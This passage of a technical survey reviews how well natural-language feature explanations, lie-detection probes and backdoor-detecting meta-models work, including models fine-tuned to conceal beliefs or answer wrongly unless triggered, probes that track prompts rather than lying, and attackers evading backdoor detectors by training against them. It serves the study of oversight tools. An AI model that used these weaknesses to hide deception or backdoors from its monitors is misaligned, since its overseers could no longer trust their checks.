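An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into feature activations, and a decoder, which turns those back into a vector. If the explanations were complete, a language model could use them to predict the feature activations in place of the encoder. EleutherAI tried this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, where about 50 of 131,000 features are active on any token. For each feature, Llama 3.1 8B read the explanation and a text, then predicted whether the feature was active on the text's last token.

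The model found 42% of the active features and correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. But with 131,000 features, a 10% error rate on the inactive ones produces about 13,000 false alarms, against some 20 correct detections. EleutherAI estimates that the rejection rate would have to be at least 99.9%. Detection scores don't reflect this problem because half of the texts in the test activate the feature. Even for features known to be active, the model's predictions of how strongly they were active had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

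In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder and measured how much the whole model's predictions worsened. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder alone made Pythia's predictions about as poor as they had been a quarter of the way through its training. Paulo and Belrose then had Llama 3 8B simulate all 32,768 transcoder features from their explanations.

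The model barely worked with the raw simulations, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to make each feature active about as often as it should be. Pythia then performed like a version with 10–15% of its training, which was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. A variant of the rescaling that used the true distribution of activations beat the zeroed MLP, so calibration was part of the problem. They attribute the poor performance mainly to the explanations, which are too vague to rule out the thousands of features that should be inactive.

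### Changing the explainer

The nonprofit lab Transluce continued to explain individual neurons but trained a better explainer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to describe a neuron from its activations. They used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. The explainer was the same size as its target, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain the far weaker GPT-2.

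Other researchers let the explainer run experiments. OpenAI had already raised scores by having GPT-4 revise explanations against counterexamples, and *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a full procedure. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that most activate an SAE feature and proposes four hypotheses about what activates it. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the system runs the text through the target model and measures the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tests it again with a different text. Several hypotheses can survive if the feature has several meanings.

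Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, listed one feature as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from an explanation that raise the feature's activation above half of its maximum in the original ten texts. SAGE's explanations scored higher than Neuronpedia's in all twelve combinations of model and layer. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.12 to 0.67. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose only from 0.12 to 0.23, so most sentences still missed the threshold. Gains in predicting activations on held-out text were smaller, and there was no gain in the same Qwen3-4B layer.

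These results cover only ten features per layer. Generative accuracy also somewhat favors SAGE, because SAGE refines its explanations by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also reports that an agent system produced better explanations than single-pass ones on Gemma 2 models. That system has a second loop that searches for new features.

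In SAEExplainer, He and colleagues train the explainer with the same kind of feedback, so the explainer doesn't need to experiment on each new feature. They give it the feature's direction instead of example texts, injecting the direction at a placeholder token and scaling it to the length of the vector already there. They first fine-tune the explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. The explainer then writes six candidate explanations for each new feature. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation its texts produce.

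The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the best of those scoring at least 15% lower, so the explainer learns from mistakes that sound plausible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round. For one Llama feature, the explanation changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" (generative accuracy 0) to one about shipbuilding for the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships (accuracy 1).

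On 300 unseen features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer's explanations had a generative accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 33.9% for Neuronpedia's defaults. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but the training reward measures nearly the same thing as this metric. The output score is more independent evidence, and SAEExplainer's results on it are less impressive. It scored 76% against 70% for GPT-5's explanations, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B it scored 38%, not far above guessing.

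Rewarding activation may also make explanations too narrow. When He et al. increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the correct answers can be predicted from the test data without the explanations. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. In texts that activate a feature, the software marks only the tokens on which the feature is fairly strong, 1.9 on average. In inactive texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, 3.6 on average, based on the count of all active tokens in the activating texts. A rule that is given this fixed number and answers "no" whenever a text has that many marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read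 the explanations.

The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it the number. A version given only the marks in a run still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Simulation data have similar flaws. Neuronpedia cuts its excerpts around the token with the strongest activation, so always predicting activation in the middle of the excerpt gives a correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five most active excerpts come first in the file. Predicting activation throughout those five scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. However, GPT-4 was not shown the order.

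The judges did not necessarily use the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing texts so that the marks alone did not reveal the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active text when its middle token was unmarked. It may have been using a shortcut, or those texts may be harder to judge.

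A published score of 0.84 is therefore not enough to judge how good an explanation is. Chen recommends reporting it alongside the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Comparisons between explanations or SAEs may still be valid. Chen could retest only one published gap between two SAEs, and removing the cues barely changed it. A test on 49 features did not show that position cues changed their ranking, but this is weak evidence because the test also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted.

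Another problem with average scores is that they count every feature equally, which better test texts would not fix. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of an SAE's total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The features that contribute most are harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so an average over all features makes an SAE look easier to interpret than it is in practice.

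## Classifiers trained on a model's activations: the case of lie detection

Probes output a label instead of a written explanation, and lie detection is one of their most studied uses. A false statement looks the same whether the target model is mistaken or lying, but the model's activations might differ. Researchers have also used language models that read activations to detect lies, but a probe needs only a few thousand parameters.

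### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for lies, a researcher collects texts labelled "honest" or "lie", runs each one through the target model without changing its weights, and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer and one token. Training then searches for a list of weights $w$, one for each entry of $h$, and a single number $b$ that make

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

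close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest texts. This is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as the baseline in its comparison of deception probes.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. The sum is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 0.82 that the text is a lie. The penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the label is "lie", and −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, if it is "honest". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the average penalty over all the texts.

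*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced these probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe after the first of sixteen blocks misclassified 94% of photographs, and a probe after the last misclassified 31%. Later layers can't add information about a photograph, since they only receive what earlier layers pass on, but they can put it into a more convenient form. The paper illustrates this with a picture of a lion next to the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, and a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

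### Choosing the token, the layer and the direction

A statement's truth can depend on its last word, so the probe has to read a token at or after that word. To find the right token, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and layer at a time. The model's answer changed when they swapped activations at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer. The effect at the last word and full stop suggested that the model stores information there about whether the whole statement is true. They visualised this model's activations at the full stop in layer 15.

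*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that truth probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested. Early layers have done little to combine the words of a statement, and the last layers mostly prepare the next token. *Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids relying on one layer by fitting a separate linear probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Researchers who use a single layer should choose it on separate validation data, because if they choose the best of 40 layers by test score, that score will be high partly by luck.

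Marks and Tegmark also propose a simpler way to get a direction, the mass-mean probe. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This can give a different direction from logistic regression. Suppose each true statement has the activation $(1 + s, s)$ and each false one $(-1 + s, s)$, where $s$ depends on something unrelated to truth, such as how formal the wording is. If formality is balanced across the two groups, the averages differ by (2, 0), which is the direction of truth in this example. Logistic regression gives a direction near (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels $s$ and leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

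Logistic regression classifies these statements perfectly, but its direction mixes truth with a correction for formality. The mass-mean direction misclassifies a statement when $s$ is large, although Marks and Tegmark give a version that corrects for this when the new statements resemble the training data. In their experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but intervening along the mass-mean direction changed the model's answers more, which makes it the better choice for finding out what the model uses.

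### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the target model has learned. Alain and Bengio found a version of this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network's layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% even when their weights were random.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same everywhere, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels. A probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label, using the activations only to identify the word. Selectivity is the accuracy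 on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the grammatical labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe was nearly as accurate with much less capacity to memorise, though its 71.2% accuracy on random labels is still high.

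Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word a single label, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the control task is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model's weights were random. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, changing the weights shouldn't have affected accuracy. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

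Random labels are less useful for testing lie detectors. A probe that memorises random labels for words can use them on new text, because words recur, but most statements appear only once. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit random labels for a few thousand statements, but it would do no better than guessing on new ones, so ordinary held-out data would expose the memorisation. The main problem for lie detection has been probes that learn a real property of the statements that happens to correlate with lying, which held-out data doesn't reveal.

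### Early truth probes and the objection from belief

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the model's activations, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. For Meta's OPT-6.7b, average accuracy was 71% at layer 20 of 32 and about 65% at the middle and last layers. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%, as did training the same classifier on vectors from BERT, an older language model. The classifier had clearly found information in OPT's activations that was hard to get with either of the other two methods.

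Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that the probes detected truth. They rebuilt them for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% when they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. Scores below 50% suggest that the probes were responding to something that stays the same when a sentence is negated, perhaps how strongly "earth" is associated with "orbit the sun".

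They also tested a method that needs no labels, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements to give each pair probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. A probe can do this by tracking truth, but also by tracking whether a statement contains the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann paired plain sentences with their negations, and the probe was right 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, it gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one.

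Better training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would therefore pass every available test but fail on the disputed questions where people would most like to use it. Even an accurate probe might not detect what the model believes. They compare it to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions. For the information a probe finds to count as a belief, the model would also have to use it.

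Marks and Tegmark answered part of this. Among negated statements, the likelier text is often false. LLaMA-2-70B, for example, continues "The city of Paris is not in" with "France". In their negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe for likely text would fail badly there. They report that probes trained on one kind of statement also worked on others, that larger models represented truth more generally, and that interventions along the truth direction made a model treat false statements as true. This is good evidence that the models use the direction for simple facts. It doesn't address the argument about common beliefs, because the statements were chosen to be uncontroversial.

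### Apollo Research's deception probes

A truth probe flags honest mistakes along with lies. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, instead trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes and replicates one of these probes.

The probe is trained on facts from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Both copies stop a few words before the end, while the sentence could still turn out true or false, so only the instruction differs. The probe learns to separate the two sets using activations from a single layer. For a new reply, it scores every token, averages the scores, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold that only 1% of replies to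 everyday requests exceed.

Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and after they corrected it the figure fell to 73.2%. At either rate, a single alarm is weak evidence if lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 replies the probe with the corrected threshold would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

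Most such tests use models that lie because a prompt tells them to. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman, using feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure the models were lying, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies from the same base models and 0.52 on lies from the fine-tuned models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

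AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the smaller drop means that the probe still picked up some of the signal and that part of the failure came from a threshold that no longer fit. Fine-tuning may not be the main cause, because the probe also did poorly when a prompt alone gave the model the secret about gender.

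Cooney and colleagues did somewhat better by asking the target model "Did you lie?" and training a probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer. That probe scored 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection of replies gave it an advantage. Across 31 models, all the detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as the target models became more capable. The UK team still doesn't think high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are possible, though it thinks lie detectors could help as one of several tools in an audit.

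### What the deception probes were detecting

In Apollo's training data, every deceptive example comes with an instruction to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested what such probes learn from such data. The researchers had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished them.

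They also built a test in which following instructions and telling the truth conflict. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the incorrect answer in the right ones, "[11]". These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 means that the probe ranks every answer backwards:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
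|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues: "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second column shows that some probes had mostly been separating the prompts, despite their reassuring results in the first. In the brackets test, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help, since the probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, scored lowest on this test, at 0.032.

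Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe from simple true and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. They labelled both possible answers as true or false, so a probe that tracked obedience would do badly in training. Perfect scores on the brackets test are unsurprising for a probe trained this way. The score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the characters and their questions were not in the training data. Other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the brackets test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 with the same character prompt.

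Whether the results with characters count as failures depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a character. Someone who thinks that a model takes on a character's beliefs could argue that a probe should not flag an answer that matches those beliefs. The brackets test doesn't depend on this question.

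Different types of deception may also not share a single signal that a probe could detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which a probe trained to detect falsehood may miss.

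### Reading the answer that a model conceals

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses the probe for a narrower task, identifying the answer that the model recognises as correct. It adapts the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology, in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

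The target model reads a multiple-choice question, and the probe takes the activation $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. The direction comes from a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \Big( x_{q,\text{correct}} - \text{average of } x_{q,j} \text{ over the wrong options} \Big)$$

This is close to a mass-mean probe, except that it compares options within the same question, so the question's topic cancels out. For a new question, each option's score is $w \cdot x_{q,j}$. The highest-scoring option counts as the recognised answer. To detect concealment, Dingeto subtracts the score of the option that the model chose from the highest score. Here are invented scores for the chemical symbol of gold:

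| Situation | Ag | Au | Fe | Pb | Model's choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Au | 0 |
| Concealed answer | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fe | 1.8 |
| Answer not known | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Fe | 0.2 |

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers. The probe still recovered the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions that the models got wrong even when answering honestly, it found the correct option only 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This baseline shows that the probe isn't solving the questions itself.

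In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was no better than this baseline in the early layers, rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline in the last layers. Accuracy also depended on the token used, with 85% for an option's last token and 53% for its first. The method needs few labelled examples, since ten questions were enough for 82% accuracy and using up to 160 made no real difference.

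Dingeto calls the method "reference-free", meaning it needs no separate honest model and no labelled collection of true statements. It still requires an answer key to identify which questions the model answers correctly. A version that finds its direction without labels did nearly as well on MMLU, a general-knowledge test (81.2% against 82.5%), although Dingeto used labels to choose among its candidate directions.

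Such a result can easily mislead. In an earlier version of the experiment, each question had only two options, so a lie revealed the right answer, and one probe scored 98.5% by reading the model's output and reversing it. Dingeto then used questions with more options, fitted the direction on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The new probe still worked, while the two-option probe fell to chance.

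The harder practical task is to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't know it. Dingeto fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. The gap between scores separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a classifier that used only the model's output behaviour. On two similar models built by others, the probe was slightly better than the output-based detector on one (0.89 against 0.85) and about equal on the other (0.85 against 0.86). Those two models gave their false answers with low confidence, which was visible in their outputs. When Gemma gave false answers confidently, the output-based detector dropped from 0.99 to 0.68, while the probe stayed near 0.95.

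There is also some evidence that the model uses the direction. Adding it at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. After Dingeto applied a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, the probe's accuracy on the removed topics fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on questions the model had never been able to answer.

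The method needs a list of candidate answers, so it doesn't work on open-ended arguments. The concealment detector also needs a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering. Like other probes, the method can be less reliable under adversarial pressure.

### Probes in Google's Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is easier than detecting lies because the evidence is in the request itself, so a language model could read it and decide. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose probes mainly because they are cheap to run. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Checking every request with a second model of similar size could double the cost of running the service. The probes cost less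 than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers in the paper's comparison.

The simplest probe, which scores each token linearly and averages the scores, failed on long inputs. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when the harmful request was surrounded by whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. It failed because the many ordinary tokens in a long prompt pull the average down. For example, if a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each and ordinary code scores −1 per token, the average in a 40-token prompt is 2, which raises an alarm. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is −0.88, and the probe misses the request.

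Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain a high-scoring token. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's chosen design takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, despite training only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

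The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in which a conversation turns harmful over several messages, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues combine all the errors into one figure, in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The simple averaging probe had a combined error of 6.18% and the selected probe 2.64%. They describe one of the other new probes as better than all the language models, but in their table that probe has an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

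The cheapest way to beat Flash was a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the savings are much better established than the gain in accuracy.

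## Classifiers that read a whole network: the case of backdoor detection

A probe classifies one text at a time, so it can only detect misbehaviour that occurs on the texts it is given. It can miss a backdoor, which makes a network misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that reads traffic signs correctly, except that it reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it. Ordinary test images don't contain the sticker, so the network passes its tests.

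The first meta-models took an entire trained network as input and classified it, for example as "clean" or "backdoored". Each training example is a trained network with a known label, and a meta-model needs thousands of them.

### Learned test images

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained about 2,000 image classifiers for each of four datasets and planted backdoors in half of them. Their detector consists of a few artificial images and a small classifier, which learn together. Every network $f_n$ processes the same images $z_1, \dots, z_M$, and the classifier $h$ reads all the outputs side by side. With ten images and ten categories, it gets 100 numbers per network. Leaving out a term that keeps the images smooth, training minimises

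$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}\big(h(f_n(z_1), \dots, f_n(z_M)),\; c_n\big)$$

where $c_n$ is the correct label for network $n$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The networks themselves stay fixed. Training changes the pixels until clean and backdoored networks respond differently to the images. Kolouri and colleagues think that each image turns into a collection of many possible triggers.

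On networks with triggers that were absent from training, ten learned images gave an AUROC of 1.00 for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It was 0.90 or 0.96 for traffic signs, depending on the type of network, and 0.92 for a harder set of photographs. Learning the images improved detection, since ten images of random noise gave 0.86 on the digits but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the other datasets.

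Xu and colleagues built a very similar detector with ten learned queries. As the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains, the two differ in the triggers they train on. Kolouri and colleagues used fixed square patterns, while Xu and colleagues drew triggers at random from a broad family:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\big((1 - \alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

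Here $x$ is the original input, $t$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ the trigger's transparency. If a pixel inside the mask has the value 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 0.9, an opaque trigger ($\alpha = 0$) changes the pixel to 0.9, while a faint one ($\alpha = 0.8$) changes it to 0.34.

They trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks this way for each task. The detector's average AUROC was 0.97 across tasks using images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It also worked on some attacks unlike those in its training, including ones that change a network's weights without poisoning its training data (0.93 to 1.00). It did worse, at 0.81 to 0.90, on types of network it had not seen, though it was trained on far fewer examples for that test. A version trained only on clean networks did no better than chance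 on some tasks.

Preparing the detector took about 14 hours for the digits, and checking a network then took under three milliseconds. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can evade it by adding its score to the loss while training the backdoored network. This always worked in Xu and colleagues' tests, and Kolouri and colleagues found the same weakness in their own detector. When Xu and colleagues gave the classifier new random weights that the attacker couldn't know, and tuned only the queries, AUROC under attack recovered to between 0.76 and 0.97.

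### Reading the weights directly

A detector that queries a network can only test its behaviour on those queries. The weights determine the network's behaviour on every possible input, so Langosco and colleagues gave their meta-model the weights instead. They trained it on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, and it was far more reliable on the kinds of trigger included in its training than on new ones.

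Weights are awkward input because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer with only ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

In an experiment at Bau Lab, David Atkinson retrained the last third of an image network 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 categories, and trained a meta-model to predict the category from the new weights. The right category was among the meta-model's top ten predictions 47% of the time at first, and 86% of the time after Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data. Its top prediction was then right 71% of the time.

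The meta-model still relied partly on shortcuts. Atkinson shuffled the neurons in one layer without moving their weights to match, which should scramble what a network does, yet the meta-model's predictions remained much better than chance. It must have been using general statistics of the weights as well as their arrangement. It also did poorly on networks that recognised two categories, where its top two predictions were both right only 1.4% of the time.

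The detectors with learned queries read a network's outputs, and the others read its weights. None of these systems reads activations, but Costarelli and colleagues describe their activation-reading model as an expansion of Langosco's architecture.

### Turning weights back into a program

A more ambitious meta-model would output the algorithm that a network carries out. Hardly any trained transformers come with a description of their algorithm, so there is almost no training data. Researchers got around this by writing the program first and compiling it into a transformer. They used RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights that implement them. With these tools, researchers can generate random programs, compile them, and train a meta-model to recover each program from its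 weights.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did this with about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. They turned each weight matrix into one input token, labeled with its type and position, and their meta-model wrote out the program piece by piece. It reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its programs gave the same results as the original. One of its programs took the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. This made no difference because the number was a count and could never be negative.

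These results may not carry over to ordinary transformers, because Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while training produces dense, irregular weights. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge thesis that Langosco co-supervised, tested how much this difference matters using three kinds of target model: unmodified Tracr models, Tracr models with the residual stream compressed to half its size, and models with every weight trained from scratch to imitate a Tracr model.

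| Target transformers | Training examples | Program tokens correct | Programs over 70% correct | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Hundreds of thousands | 73% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

The 73% here is a share of tokens, so it isn't comparable with Thurnherr and Riesen's 73% of whole programs. Part of the decline may come from the smaller training sets. But even the models trained from scratch were easier targets than ordinary models, because Baker trained them to match the compiled model's intermediate results at every step.

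Scale is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the transformers it reads. The RASP code it produces isn't easy to read either. A blog post about the project, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, compares RASP to assembly code, the low-level language just above a processor's raw instructions.

### Language models that read weights

In 2026, researchers began giving language models the weights of other networks as input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion weights, to read one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. They convert each row of a weight matrix into a vector of the length Qwen uses, add a marker for the matrix the row came from, and inject the result next to a question in English.

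Kabra and colleagues first tested whether Qwen could use the weights of a small transformer to predict its output. When Qwen had to simulate an entire MLP at once, accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that ignored the MLP's weights and used only its input would have scored 45.1%, and Qwen had learned this shortcut. They then split the computation into five steps. In each step, Qwen did one multiplication by a weight matrix, and ordinary code did the rest. Accuracy rose to 99%, but mostly because Qwen no longer had to combine the steps itself.

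For backdoor detection, they trained Qwen to answer 17 questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons. About 4,400 networks served as examples, many with deliberate faults but none with a backdoor. On new networks, half of them backdoored, they combined the answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score. AUROC was 0.93 for a standard backdoor with its trigger at the first token, and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds:

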